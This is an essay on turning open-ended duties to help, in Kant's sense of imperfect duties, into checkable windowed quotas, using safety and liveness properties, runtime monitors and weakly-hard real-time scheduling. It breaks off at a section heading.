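# Quotas and sliding windows for open-ended duties to help

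## Duties to help that leave open when, whom and how much

Beneficence is acting for the good of others, especially by helping people in need. Moral philosophers commonly treat it as a duty, but one that does not specify whom to help, when or how much. This leaves people room for their own lives, but it also makes a breach hard to detect. One remedy is to require a minimum number of helpful acts per period, as in "help at least so many times in every so many days". Anyone with a record of the helper's acts can then check compliance by counting.

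Suppose Ana borrows 50 dollars from Ben on Monday and promises to repay him on Friday. If she hasn't repaid him by the end of Friday, she broke her promise that day, and we can say so without knowing her character or her plans. Now suppose that Ana also has a duty to help people in need, and that she helps nobody for all of March. It is hard to pick out a day in March on which she broke that duty, because on the 1st she had thirty more days in the month to help, and even on the 31st she could still help in April. Yet if she continues to help nobody until she dies, she will have failed to do what the duty required.

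Portmore (2015), in *Transitivity, Moral Latitude, and Supererogation*, gives the extreme case of Mr. Scrooge, who lives from 1920 to 1995 and helps someone else only once, on Christmas Eve 1938, when he finds a five-dollar bill and gives it to the Salvation Army. Portmore holds that Scrooge had no obligation to give away even that bill, since he was 18 and still had plenty of chances to help, but that he fell far short of what beneficence demands. If both judgements are right, a person can break the duty over a lifetime without breaking it on any particular day.

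### Perfect and imperfect duties

Philosophers call the duty to keep a promise perfect and the duty to help imperfect, without meaning to rank one above the other. Schroeder, in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, traces the terms to the seventeenth century, when Hugo Grotius distinguished rights that a person may enforce from rights that a person may not, and Samuel Pufendorf restated the distinction mainly in terms of duties. Today a perfect duty is usually introduced as a duty to do or omit a definite kind of act, and an imperfect duty as one that leaves open when, for whom and how much one must act. Philosophers have not agreed on a precise definition, and Schroeder cites a survey that found eight in the literature and missed several others. He adds that almost everyone agrees that if there are any imperfect duties, beneficence is one.

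Most of the discussion starts from Immanuel Kant. In a note in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a perfect duty as one that "permits no exception to the advantage of inclination", where inclination is whatever a person happens to want (4:421 in the standard volume and page numbering). He says in the note that he is departing from the terminology of the schools, and he puts off the full division of duties to a later book.

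Kant illustrates the distinction with a test for maxims, the personal policies on which people act. The test is whether a person could will that everyone followed his maxim, as if by a law of nature. In one example, a man short of money plans to borrow it by promising a repayment he knows he will not make. If everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises and the plan could not work, so the maxim cannot even be thought as a universal law. In another, a man who is doing well sees others struggling and resolves to contribute nothing to their welfare. Kant allows that the human race could survive if everyone followed that policy (4:423). But he thinks nobody can will this, because everyone may some day need help, and the man would have robbed himself of any hope of getting it. Kant says that maxims that fail the test as the borrower's does conflict with strict or narrow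 duty, while those that fail as the second man's does conflict only with wide duty (4:424).

The argument against the refuser condemns only the policy of never helping. Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, points out that Kant does not say which policy should replace it, so the example gives no guidance on whom to help or how much. Galvin also notes that few if any of the people who pass up a chance to help have adopted "never help" as a policy.

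Kant explains this openness in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), in the part that one English translation calls *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*. He argues that morality requires people to have certain goals, including the happiness of others. A law that prescribes such a goal governs a person's maxims rather than particular acts. It therefore leaves latitude and "cannot definitely assign how and how much we should do" for the goal (6:390). At 6:393 he applies this to beneficence. A person must sacrifice part of his own welfare to others without hope of return, but no one can set definite limits to that part, since much depends on what each person judges his true needs to be. A policy of giving up one's own true needs for other people's happiness would contradict itself if everyone followed it.

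For Kant, fulfilling an imperfect duty earns merit (+a). Failing to act on it usually counts as 0, a mere lack of moral worth, and becomes a demerit (−a) only when the person has made it a principle not to comply. On this scoring, a person can go a month without helping anyone and do no wrong, because each failure to help can count as 0.

### Whom, when and how much

A duty to help can let a donor choose whom to help, when to give and how much. She may choose between Oxfam and the Red Cross, in Schroeder's example, and she may give next month instead of today. The duty does not demand as much as she could possibly give, but Schroeder thinks there is a minimum, and that one percent of income, for instance, is too little. Under a loan agreement, by contrast, the borrower owes a stated sum to a stated person, often on a stated date.

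The three kinds of latitude need not go together. A son who has promised to telephone his mother now and then can still choose when to call her. A worker who gives a tenth of each month's pay to charity has fixed the amount and the month but can still choose the charity. So a person can make a duty more definite by fixing only when, whom or how much to help.

Every duty leaves some choice. Ana may repay Ben in tens or in fives, and Schroeder reports that the philosopher Michael Stocker used cases like this to argue that having several ways to fulfil a duty cannot be what makes it imperfect. In Portmore's *Latitude, Supererogation, and Imperfect Duties* (2023), a perfect duty lets a person choose only which instance of the required act to perform, while an imperfect duty also lets her choose, up to a point, whether to do more or less of it. Ana's duty to repay Ben is perfect, so she may choose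 the banknotes but not the amount.

The Kant scholar Thomas E. Hill interprets this freedom broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* explains that, on his reading, perfect and imperfect duties differ in form. A perfect duty has the form "one must never (or always) do this in such circumstances", and an imperfect duty has the form "one must sometimes and to some extent do this". As Wilson (2017) describes Hill's reading, people have standing and serious obligations to give aid but may forgo some opportunities to give it. Others hold that only another duty can excuse passing up a chance to help.

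Hill's view also requires more than helping "sometimes". The abstract of Hill's *Meeting Needs and Doing Favors* (2002) describes beneficence as a rather minimal and indeterminate requirement, which a person must supplement with judgement. Portmore quotes Hill as asking people to make the happiness of others a "serious, major, continually relevant, life-shaping end", though this still doesn't set a number.

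People may choose when to help if need is constant and no one person can meet all of it, but not in an emergency. Schroeder takes it as common ground among people who believe in imperfect duties that a passer-by must pull a drowning child from a shallow pond, even at the cost of a 250-dollar suit, although she need not send every spare 250 dollars to Oxfam.

### The answer "later"

At the end of March someone asks Ana why she has helped nobody, and she answers that she will do it later. A duty to help sometimes is compatible with a month of helping nobody, so she can give the same answer at the end of April and again at the end of the year. Her record doesn't show whether she means it or is stalling. In computer science terms, the promise to Ben is a safety property, meaning that any breach shows up after finitely many steps, while "help sometimes" is a liveness property, since any finite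 record, however bad, can be continued in a way that satisfies it.

Schroeder has a related complaint, which concerns the content of the duty more than the evidence for a breach. A duty is something a person must do, and he infers that it needs an exact lower limit. He reasons that if the duty doesn't require giving any particular sum, nobody has to give anything, so there is no duty. If it does require some sums, the largest of them is the lower limit. Philosophers who think duties can have vague limits will resist this argument, but a vague limit doesn't help someone who has to decide from the record whether Ana has done enough.

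Several people may be in that position. One is an auditor, such as the manager of a volunteer scheme or a tenants' association that pays a caretaker partly to help the residents. Auditors can see logs and receipts but not intentions.

The designer of an AI system has the same need at an earlier stage, because she must specify what the system should do before it acts. The difficulty has already arisen in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral constraints into such systems. Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, describe an elder-care robot, still in development, that has to weigh many prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty outweighs them. Such a robot could put off a given favour every day, each time for an acceptable reason, and its designer would want to know when the repeated delays amount to a failure of duty.

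*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) presents a formal model of Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, and describes his arguments for wide duties as vaguer than his others and harder to handle. In its test case, Bob has everything he needs and chooses not to save Alice from drowning. Under two readings of "treating someone as a means", the model permits Bob either to save her or not to. A formal rule that can miss such a clear failure to help probably can't identify the point at which a series of small omissions becomes too long.

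The agent herself may also want a check. Kant observes that people who break a duty seldom reject it; they allow themselves an exception, perhaps "only for this once" (4:424). Such exceptions are easy to allow when a duty has no dates, because no single exception breaks it. He also thinks that nobody can be certain her motives were pure in even a single action, though she may have no doubt that the action was lawful. Ana can count the days on which she helped someone last week, even if she cannot tell whether she has really made other people's happiness her goal.

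### Two numbers in place of "sometimes"

The proposed rewriting requires a person to help at least k times in every window of length W. The quota, k, is the minimum number of helpful acts in each window, and W is the window's length in days. Ana can no longer answer "later" indefinitely, because help she gives after a window has closed does not count towards that window's quota.

Parts of this rewriting are familiar in philosophy. Schroeder counts "quota views", on which an imperfect duty is a duty to perform a specified number of acts from a set, among the most popular accounts. In passing, he contrasts a maxim of helping the poor every Sunday with a maxim of helping them one day each week. The second is already a windowed quota, with k = 1 and W = 7. Portmore (2023) derives from beneficence a duty to take up a "sufficient number" of favourable opportunities over one's life. The rewriting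 replaces "sufficient" with a figure and the lifetime with a much shorter period. Both changes matter. With a duty to help a hundred times but no deadline, a person could still put off helping just as before.

Portmore gives a still closer example. Carlos has promised to visit his grandmother in hospital at least twice during the week, but he goes only once, on Tuesday. He did not have to go on any particular day, since Wednesday and Thursday would have been enough, as would Wednesday and Friday. By the end of the week he has still broken his promise, and anyone with a list of visitors can confirm it. Carlos set the number and the period himself when he made the promise, whereas a general duty to help does not begin with anyone setting them. Kant gives no value for the number k or the period W, and he denied that anyone could assign the duty definite limits, so anyone who chooses values must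 justify them separately.

The rest of the discussion can use one example, a helper (a person or a robot) who works in an apartment building. Residents want shopping carried upstairs, a prescription fetched, and a letter read aloud to a man with poor sight. With k = 2, W = 7 days, and at most one act counted per day, the helper must help on at least two different days in every seven-day window. Without the daily limit, two errands on one Monday afternoon would meet the quota for the whole week.

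Number the days 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the helper performs at least one qualifying act on day $t$, and 0 if not. For a window that begins on day $s$, the requirement is

$$x_s + x_{s+1} + x_{s+2} + x_{s+3} + x_{s+4} + x_{s+5} + x_{s+6} \ge 2$$

or, for any quota and any window length,

$$\sum_{t=s}^{s+W-1} x_t \ge k.$$

The inequality must hold for every day $s$ on which a window begins. If the windows are calendar weeks and day 1 is a Monday, those days are 1, 8, 15 and so on. If a window may begin on any day, $s$ takes every value and the windows overlap. For simplicity, we also assume that the building's residents have agreed beforehand which acts qualify, and that on every day at least one of them could use some help.

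The helper keeps much of the old latitude. They may still choose any resident, and may choose the days within a window as long as two of them remain available. There is now a minimum amount of help, but it is measured in acts regardless of their size, so reading one letter counts as much as an afternoon of carrying boxes.

Suppose that the windows are calendar weeks and that the log for the first 14 days records help only on days 2, 5 and 9. The total for the first week is 2, which meets the quota. The total for the second week is 1, so the helper is in breach at the end of day 14, even if they intend to carry someone's shopping on day 15, because that errand will count towards the third week.

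## Why an open-ended duty cannot be checked and a windowed one can

The helper's breach on day 14 is final, but if their only duty were to keep helping, no one could tell from the same log whether they had met it or breached it. Computer scientists have studied the same difference in programs that may run indefinitely, asking which requirements an observer can check while the program is still running.

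### Traces, safety and liveness

The standard definitions come from Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985), which models a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of sequences that satisfy some requirement. For the helper in the apartment building, the state on day $t$ is $x_t$, so a run is an infinite string of digits such as 0100100010…, and an auditor on day $n$ has seen only the first $n$ digits.

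A safety property prohibits some "bad thing". If the bad thing happens, it happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that comes later can undo it. Write $x_{\le n}$ for the first $n$ days of a trace $x$, and $uy$ for a finite record $u$ followed by an infinite continuation $y$. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every trace $x$,

$$x \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } n \text{ such that } x_{\le n}\,y \notin P \text{ for every } y.$$

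For Ana's promise to repay Ben, that $n$ is the Friday on which the money was due.

A liveness property requires some "good thing", and the good thing can still happen however badly matters have gone so far. In symbols, $P$ is a liveness property if

$$\text{for every finite record } u \text{ there is a } y \text{ such that } uy \in P.$$

The "good thing" in Alpern and Schneider's definition can be an endless series of events. One of their examples is the requirement that a process make progress infinitely often, which has the same form as a requirement that the helper never permanently stop helping.

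Many rules combine a safety property with a liveness property, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of one of each. Suppose the building's rules forbid the helper to enter a flat uninvited and require the helper to keep helping. An auditor can catch a breach of the first rule on the day it happens, but no record can ever prove a breach of the second.

### What a monitor can decide

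A finite record is a bad prefix if every continuation violates the requirement, and a good prefix if every continuation satisfies it. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) defines a monitor as a function that reads the record so far and returns "true" for a good prefix, "false" for a bad one and "?" for anything else. "True" and "false" are final, but "?" may change as the record grows.

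A monitor can give a final verdict on some liveness properties. If "help sometimes" means "help at least once", Portmore's Scrooge complied when he made his one gift, and a monitor could have returned "true" that day. For a duty to help a hundred times with no deadline, a monitor can return "true" on the hundredth occasion, though it can never return "false". But if Portmore is right that Scrooge still failed in beneficence, one act can't discharge the duty, and the natural fix is to require people to keep helping.

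A monitor can't confirm that duty either. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, calls a property monitorable if every finite record has some finite extension that is a good or a bad prefix, so a verdict always remains possible. All safety properties are monitorable, but "infinitely often $\psi$" is not, unless $\psi$ is trivially true or trivially false. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give an example that explains why. Doing something infinitely often means doing it at least once, at least twice, at least three times, and so on without end. A monitor can confirm any single item on this list, but never all of them.

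### Four versions of "keep helping"

The following versions of the duty, and the proofs about them, use definitions from this literature, which is about programs and servers and doesn't discuss duties to help.

- **Infinitely often.** For every day $n$ there is a day $t \ge n$ on which the helper helps.
- **Bounded gaps.** There is some number $B$ such that every $B$ consecutive days include a day of help, but the duty does not say what $B$ is.
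- **Long-run average.** The share of days with help, $A_n = (x_1 + \dots + x_n)/n$, stays at or above a stated rate $c > 0$ in the long run. It may dip below $c$, but by an amount that shrinks to nothing. In symbols, $\liminf_{n\to\infty} A_n \ge c$.
- **Windowed quota.** Every $W$ consecutive days include at least $k$ days of help, with $k$ and $W$ both stated.

A duty to help "infinitely often" is too weak morally, as well as difficult to check. Suppose the helper helps on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. They satisfy the duty because there is always another day on which they will help. But by day $2^m$ they have helped only $m+1$ times, and the share of days with help, $(m+1)/2^m$, falls to zero. They help on day 8,192, in the twenty-third year, and then not again until day 16,384, in the forty-fifth.

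A duty that bounds the gaps between acts of help excludes the doubling record, whose gaps grow without limit. It may also be what people mean by an open-ended requirement. According to *From Liveness to Promptness*, designers who specify that something will happen "eventually" usually mean a limited wait of unknown length. But if nobody names the limit, it could be fifty years. A duty to maintain a long-run average also excludes the doubling record, but it permits longer and longer absences if they are rare enough. If a helper takes $m$ days off starting on day $2^m$, for each $m$, and helps on all other days, the share of days on which they help still approaches 1.

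### Why no record settles the first three

After any record $u$ of $n$ days, even one with no help, the helper could still help every day from then on. They would then help infinitely often. Their gaps would be bounded, because any $n+1$ consecutive days include at least one day after day $n$. Their average after $m$ more days would be at least $m/(n+m)$, which approaches 1 as $m$ grows, so it would meet any rate $c$. So $u$ is not a bad prefix for any of these three duties.

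Now suppose that the helper never helps again after $u$. They do not help infinitely often, no number $B$ limits their gaps, and their average falls to 0. So $u$ is not a good prefix either. Since $u$ could be any record, a monitor for any of these three duties returns "?" forever. Ferrando and Cardoso propose monitors that save computing power by stopping once no final verdict can come, which for these duties would be before day 1.

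The result for averages holds even though c is stated in advance. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, explain it with an imaginary "ghost monitor", which tracks every value that is still possible given the observations so far. Their example is a server that receives requests and grants them. A single wait of eleven seconds refutes the claim that the longest wait is at most ten seconds. But no finite record refutes a claim that the average wait is at least, or at most, ten seconds, because the average depends on an infinite future that can outweigh any past. Likewise, after any record, the helper's long-run rate could still be anything from 0 to 1.

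Allowing the monitor some error doesn't make an open-ended duty checkable. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) defines an approximate kind of safety, in which the monitor may miss violations smaller than a fixed error bound. If a helper never helps, their true rate is 0, but after any number of idle days a rate of 1 is still possible. The error bound would therefore have to be 1, which is the whole range of possible rates.

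Ten years without a single act of help is evidence of failure, and an auditor could issue provisional verdicts based on it. Amjad and colleagues describe a version of temporal logic, the formal language in which computer scientists write such requirements, that gives a similar presumptive verdict when no final one is available. It treats the record as if it were complete, with no guarantee that the verdict is sound. For "infinitely often" the results would be erratic, because in a complete finite record, every day has a day of help on or after it exactly when the last day is a day of help. Ana would pass on any evening when she had helped that day and fail on any other, whatever she had done in the previous ten years. A running average would be steadier, but she could still reply that she will make up the shortfall later, and the record would not prove her wrong.

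### Why a checkable rule needs deadlines

Any breach of the windowed quota can be detected from a finite record. If a trace breaks the quota, some window from day $s$ to day $s+W-1$ contains fewer than $k$ days of help. An auditor with the record up to day $s+W-1$ has seen that whole window, and no continuation can add help to it. So that record is a bad prefix, and the windowed quota is a safety property.

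Henzinger (1992) makes the corresponding point about computer systems in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*. The requirement that something good happen eventually is a classical liveness property, while the requirement that it happen within a certain time has many characteristics of safety. Heim and Dimitrova, in *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications*, likewise handle time-limited requirements in a fragment of temporal logic reserved for safety properties.

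Any checkable rule that guarantees continued help must impose deadlines. If a rule is a safety property and everyone who complies with it helps infinitely often, then for each day there is a later date by which every complying helper will have helped again.

To see why, suppose there is no such date for day 100. Then for every number $m$, some complying helper does nothing for the $m$ days after day 100. There are only $2^{100}$ possible records of the first 100 days, so at least one record $u$ must belong to such helpers for arbitrarily large $m$. Consider a helper whose first 100 days are $u$ and who never helps again. Every finite part of their record, starting from day 1, is also the beginning of some complying helper's record, so no finite part shows a violation. Because the rule is a safety property, this helper complies. But they never help after day 100, which contradicts the assumption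 that everyone who complies helps infinitely often.

The argument doesn't show that the deadlines must be evenly spaced. "Help on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on" is a safety property with a deadline after every day, but it lets the share of days with help fall toward zero. A constant window length prevents this. Any stretch of $n$ days contains at least $\lfloor n/W \rfloor$ non-overlapping windows, each with at least $k$ days of help, so the long-run average is at least $k/W$. The helper also can't be idle for more than $W-k$ days in a row, because a window with $W-k+1$ idle days has at most $k-1$ days of help. With two days in every seven, the average is at least 2/7 and the longest idle stretch is five days. Anyone who meets the windowed quota therefore helps infinitely often, with bounded gaps, and meets any required average up to $k/W$.

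### A monitor for the windowed quota

When a window may begin on any day, the auditor can check the rule by keeping only the dates of the $k$ most recent days on which help was given.

1. Start with an empty list of dates.
2. At the end of each day $t$, if the helper helped that day, add $t$ to the list. If the list now has more than $k$ dates, delete the oldest.
3. From day $W$ on, report a breach if the list has fewer than $k$ dates, or if its oldest date is $W$ or more days ago.

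The window that ends today consists of today and the previous $W-1$ days. It contains at least $k$ days of help exactly when the $k$-th most recent day of help was at most $W-1$ days ago. The third step tests this condition.

The earlier log records help on days 2, 5 and 9 only. With $k=2$ and $W=7$, the monitor reports nothing for the first six days and then proceeds as follows.

| Day | Help today? | Dates on the list | Age of the older date | Verdict |
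|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | no | 2, 5 | 5 | no breach so far |
| 8 | no | 2, 5 | 6 | no breach so far |
| 9 | yes | 5, 9 | 4 | no breach so far |
| 10 | no | 5, 9 | 5 | no breach so far |
| 11 | no | 5, 9 | 6 | no breach so far |
| 12 | no | 5, 9 | 7 | breach (days 6 to 12) |
| 13 | no | 5, 9 | 8 | breach (days 7 to 13) |
| 14 | no | 5, 9 | 9 | breach (days 8 to 14) |

The monitor first reports a shortfall on day 12, two days earlier than under calendar weeks, because the stretch from day 6 to day 12 contains only one day of help. The verdict on the whole trace is "false" from then on, even if the helper never misses another day. An auditor who wants to know whether the helper has improved should therefore keep the monitor running and list each window that falls short.

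During the first window, the monitor can report a breach up to $k-1$ days after it became certain. If the helper has done nothing by the end of day 6, they can no longer fit two days of help into days 1 to 7, but the monitor doesn't report the breach until the end of day 7. After the first window, the monitor is never late. Suppose every window so far has met its quota and the helper now helps every day. Each time the window moves forward, it loses at most one day of help and gains one, so the total never drops below $k$. The helper can therefore still comply until a window falls short.

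### What the gain costs

The windowed quota forbids many patterns of helping that the open-ended duty allows. Suppose Ana helps in the building every day from June to September and does nothing there for the rest of the year. She helps on 122 days a year, more than the roughly 104 that two days a week would require. She helps infinitely often, with bounded gaps and at an average rate above 2/7, but she breaches the windowed quota every October. Her neighbours may have good reason to prefer someone steadier, since a man who can't read a letter in January gains little from help in July. If she were raising money for a distant charity instead, the timing might hardly matter, but she would still breach the quota.

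A week has $2^7 = 128$ possible patterns of help, and the rule excludes the 8 with fewer than two days of help, or one in sixteen. The fraction of 52-week logs that pass in every calendar week is $(120/128)^{52}$, or about 3.5 percent, and it is smaller still if windows may begin on any day. The open-ended duty excludes no 52-week log, because each has some continuation that satisfies it. This count unrealistically treats every log as equally likely, although people have habits, but it illustrates how a rule that excludes few weekly patterns can exclude most year-long logs.

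The other drawback of the windowed quota is that nobody can conclusively confirm compliance while the helper goes on acting. One idle week after ten years of perfect weeks is a breach, so an auditor can certify only that no breach has occurred so far. Amjad and colleagues call a property strongly monitorable if a finite observation is always enough to show that it has been satisfied or violated, and the windowed quota does not meet this definition.

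If the helper's contract has an end date, the monitor can return a final "true" or "false" for the whole contract on the last evening. A 365-day contract, for example, contains 359 seven-day windows to check. Even without an end date, the monitor can judge each window once it closes, which may be enough for a tenants' association that pays its caretaker monthly.

### Checking the duty at death

One might reply that even an open-ended duty can be checked once the helper dies, because the record is then complete and nobody has to guess about the future.

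The duty has to be stated differently for a finite life, since nobody can help infinitely often in one. Alpern and Schneider treat a program that stops as repeating its last state forever, which works well for software. For a helper, this would mean that someone who dies on a day of helping counts as having helped forever, while someone who dies the next day, without helping again, does not. A better restatement would require a total amount of help over the whole life, or help on a certain share of its days. The person's complete record would then show whether they had met the duty. Portmore judges Scrooge in this way.

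The reply does show that an open-ended duty needn't be empty, since a biographer can establish that someone failed in it. But the verdict comes too late for Scrooge to improve or for anyone he might have helped, and it usually can't come much sooner. If Ana owed 1,000 days of help over her life and had given none, her failure would become certain less than three years before her death, and only to someone who knew when she would die. Until then she could still say she would help later. To reach a verdict while Ana can still act on it, an auditor has to judge her over a period shorter than her life, such as the window $W$.

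## Fixed windows, sliding windows and windows counted in opportunities

Before an auditor can apply a windowed quota, someone must decide where each window begins and what it counts. These choices can change the date of a breach, as they did for the helper who helped only on days 2, 5 and 9. Engineers make similar choices when designing real-time systems, which are computer systems that must produce results by a deadline.

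### How engineers limit missed deadlines

Many programs repeat the same job, with a deadline each time, and still work acceptably if they miss a few. In *Skip-Over*, Koren and Shasha (1996) call such tasks "occasionally skippable" and give examples from video reception to aircraft control. An overall limit on the share of misses isn't enough, because it doesn't restrict when they happen. In *Dynamic Window-Constrained Scheduling of Real-Time Streams in Media Servers*, West, Zhang and colleagues (2004) illustrate this with an audio stream. Scattered losses only make the sound noisier, but consecutive losses can remove a whole section. Similarly, a duty to help at a certain average rate allows long stretches without any help.

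The usual remedy is the (m,k)-firm deadline, which West and colleagues credit to Hamdaoui and Ramanathan. It requires a task to meet at least m deadlines in every k consecutive runs, and *Energy-Constrained Scheduling for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems* (AlEnawy and Aydin) calls any shortfall a dynamic failure. *Weakly hard real-time systems* (Bernat, Burns and Llamosi, 2001) introduced the broader term "weakly hard" for systems that can tolerate a clearly specified degree of missed deadlines, and defined four such constraints. According to *Job-Class-Level Fixed Priority Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems* (Choi, Kim and Zhu), the four differ in whether they count met or missed deadlines, and in whether they count them in any order or only when they are consecutive.

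Engineers still use the model. *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes* (Moyano, Hammadeh and colleagues, 2024) considers the on-board computers of CALLISTO, a reusable rocket that the French, German and Japanese space agencies are developing. The rocket's control algorithms can tolerate an occasional missed deadline.

These models apply to the helper if each day counts as one run of a task, a day of help as a met deadline and an idle day as a missed one. Notation varies between papers, so the same pair of numbers can stand for a minimum number of successes in one and a maximum number of failures in another.

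| Source | Notation | Requirement | Quota k | Window W | "Two days in seven" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlEnawy and Aydin | (m, k) | at least m met in any k consecutive runs | their m | their k | (2, 7) |
| Choi and colleagues | (m, K) | at most m missed in any K consecutive runs | K − m | K | (5, 7) |
| West and colleagues | x/y | at most x missed in each fixed window of y | y − x | y | 5/7 |

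West and colleagues use fixed windows, which do not overlap, while the other two papers use sliding windows. None of these papers is about duties to help, so the comparisons below apply their definitions to a new case.

### Calendar weeks and sliding weeks

Suppose the helper must help on two days in each calendar week, Monday to Sunday. They help on Monday and Tuesday of the first week, then on Saturday and Sunday of the second. Both weeks meet the quota, but the helper is idle for the ten days in between.

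An idle stretch under this rule can last at most ten days. It cannot include a whole week, so it touches at most two weeks, each with at most five idle days. In general, fixed windows allow up to $2(W-k)$ idle days in a row, twice the sliding-window limit of $W-k$ (five days here).

The helper goes ten days without helping only by getting the work done early one week and putting it off until the end of the next. Someone who helps every Monday and Tuesday, or every weekend, is never idle for more than five days in a row.

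Anyone who satisfies the sliding rule also satisfies the fixed rule, because calendar weeks are among the seven-day stretches that the sliding rule covers. AlEnawy and Aydin observe that the reverse does not hold, and the ten-day absence is a counterexample. The sliding rule amounts to seven fixed rules at once, with weeks that begin on Monday, on Tuesday and so on. The helper above passes if weeks begin on Monday but fails if they begin on Thursday, because the week from day 4 to day 10 then contains no help.

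A fixed rule still guarantees some help in every sufficiently long stretch of days. West and colleagues state, without giving a proof, that $k$ successes in each fixed window of $W$ runs guarantee $k$ successes in any $2W-k$ consecutive runs. For the helper, this means two days of help in any 12 consecutive days.

If a stretch of $2W-k$ days includes a whole window, it includes at least $k$ days of help. If it doesn't, it covers the end of one window and the beginning of the next, and leaves out exactly $k$ of their $2W$ days. The two windows together have at least $2k$ days of help. At most $k$ of these can fall on the days left out, so at least $k$ fall within the stretch.

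Twelve is the smallest number for which this works, because the 11 days from day 2 to day 12 in the example include only one day of help. The guarantee is slightly weaker if two errands on the same day count as two acts. The helper could then run two errands on day 1 and two on day 14, with twelve idle days between them. A stretch must last at least $2W-1$ days, here 13, to be certain to include a whole calendar week and therefore two acts.

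A tenants' association might want the protection of the sliding rule but find fixed windows easier to follow. It could shorten the fixed windows until $2W-k$ is no more than seven. With $k=2$, the longest suitable window is four days, so the helper would have to help on two days in every block of four. This raises the required share of days from 2/7 to 1/2, a large increase for the sake of a simpler calendar. A fixed timetable requires much less help. If the helper always comes on Monday and Thursday, every seven-day stretch includes one of each, so two days a week are enough.

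Sliding windows have a drawback when one helper has separate duties to several people. West and colleagues describe pinwheel scheduling, in which several activities share a series of time slots and each needs a minimum number of slots in any run of a given length. Suppose a caretaker can help only one resident a day and must help Ruth one day in every 2, Omar one day in every 3 and Lena one day in every 12. Over 12 days this takes 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 days, which seems to leave one day spare.

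With fixed windows, the caretaker can meet every quota by helping Ruth on every odd-numbered day, Omar on days 2, 4, 8 and 10, and Lena on day 6, then repeating the pattern every 12 days. With sliding windows, no timetable works. If the caretaker helps Lena on any day other than the very first, Ruth must have help on the day before and the day after, since otherwise she would go two days without it. Omar then gets no help on any of those three days. Someone who chooses sliding windows for a caretaker with several such duties may therefore have to lower the quotas or hire more help.

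### Equal rates, different rules

Two rules can require help on the same share of days and still differ in what they allow. Suppose one sliding rule requires help on at least one day in any three consecutive days, and another requires it on at least two days in any six. Anyone who follows the one-in-three rule also follows the two-in-six rule, because any six consecutive days split into two groups of three, each with at least one day of help. But a helper who helps on days 1, 2, 7, 8, 13, 14 and so on follows the two-in-six rule, with exactly two days of help in any six, and breaks the one-in-three rule by doing nothing on days 3, 4 and 5.

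The same reasoning applies whenever someone multiplies both numbers by the same whole number greater than 1. The new rule requires the same average but is easier to satisfy, because the helper can bunch the work. The following table compares five rules, counting at most one act a day.

| Rule | Least share of days | Longest idle stretch | Shortest stretch certain to include two days of help |
|---|---|---|---|
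| 1 in every 3 days, sliding | 1/3 | 2 days | 6 days |
| 2 in every 6 days, sliding | 1/3 | 4 days | 6 days |
| 2 in every 7 days, sliding | 2/7 | 5 days | 7 days |
| 2 in each calendar week | 2/7 | 10 days | 12 days |
| 4 in every 14 days, sliding | 2/7 | 10 days | 12 days |

The last two rules have the same figures, but neither implies the other. Someone who helps on the first four days of every fortnight satisfies "4 in every 14" but breaks the calendar rule, because they miss every second calendar week. Someone who helps early in the first week, on any two days of the second and late in the third meets the calendar rule but breaks "4 in every 14". The 14 days from the middle of the first week to the middle of the third include only the two days of help in the second week.

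A limit on consecutive idle days is also a windowed quota. Choi and colleagues point out that allowing at most x consecutive misses is the same as allowing at most x misses in any x + 1 runs. "Never be idle for more than five days in a row" therefore means "help on at least one day in any six consecutive days". The sliding rule of two days in seven implies this limit but requires more. A helper who helps on days 1, 7, 13 and so on is never idle for more than five days in a row, but the seven days from day 2 to day 8 include only one day of help.

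Engineers call one constraint harder than another if every sequence that satisfies it also satisfies the other. Moyano and colleagues use this relation to replace an awkward constraint with a simpler, harder one. For a limit of five misses in seven runs, their formulas give a pattern of one success followed by two misses, which corresponds to helping on one day in three. A helper who follows this pattern only has to remember not to skip more than two days in a row to meet the quota of two days in seven, but must help on about 122 days a year instead of 104.

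### Days and opportunities

The comparison so far assumes that somebody in the building needs help every day. If all the residents go away for two weeks in August, even a willing helper can't meet a quota of two days in seven, and may try to meet it with errands that nobody wants.

Real-time computing usually measures windows in runs of a task. Bernat and colleagues define a window as "a given number of invocations", where an invocation is an occasion when the task is due to run. For the helper, the equivalent is an opportunity, an occasion when a resident needs help that the helper could give. The quota then becomes "help on at least two of any seven consecutive opportunities". When the building is empty in August, there are no opportunities to help, so nobody breaches the duty.

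This change also removes the limit on how long a resident may have to wait. The helper can pass over five opportunities in a row, whether they arise in one morning or over five weeks. If residents need help only once a week, six weeks can pass between acts of help. If seven people need help on the same Saturday, the helper must help at least two of them. But under a quota counted in days, two errands on one Saturday would count as only one day of help.

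Counting opportunities also lets the helper reduce the duty by avoiding people. Suppose they usually pass 70 people a month who could use help. These 70 opportunities contain ten separate groups of seven, so the helper owes at least 20 acts of help. If they start using the back stairs and meet only seven such people in a month, they can satisfy the quota with two.

Task schedulers don't have this loophole. In the models that Choi and colleagues study, jobs arrive periodically or with a minimum time between them, and the scheduler decides only which one to run. But a helper partly controls which needs they come across. So anyone who borrows the idea of counting in opportunities from computing also has to prevent the helper from choosing how many there are.

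The auditor also needs a different log. A record of acts shows whether the helper met a quota counted in days, but it doesn't show which opportunities they passed over. The residents could write their requests in a book in the lobby, giving the auditor a list the helper didn't compile. But the book would leave out anyone too shy or ill to ask, who may need help most.

### Excused days and a duty to look

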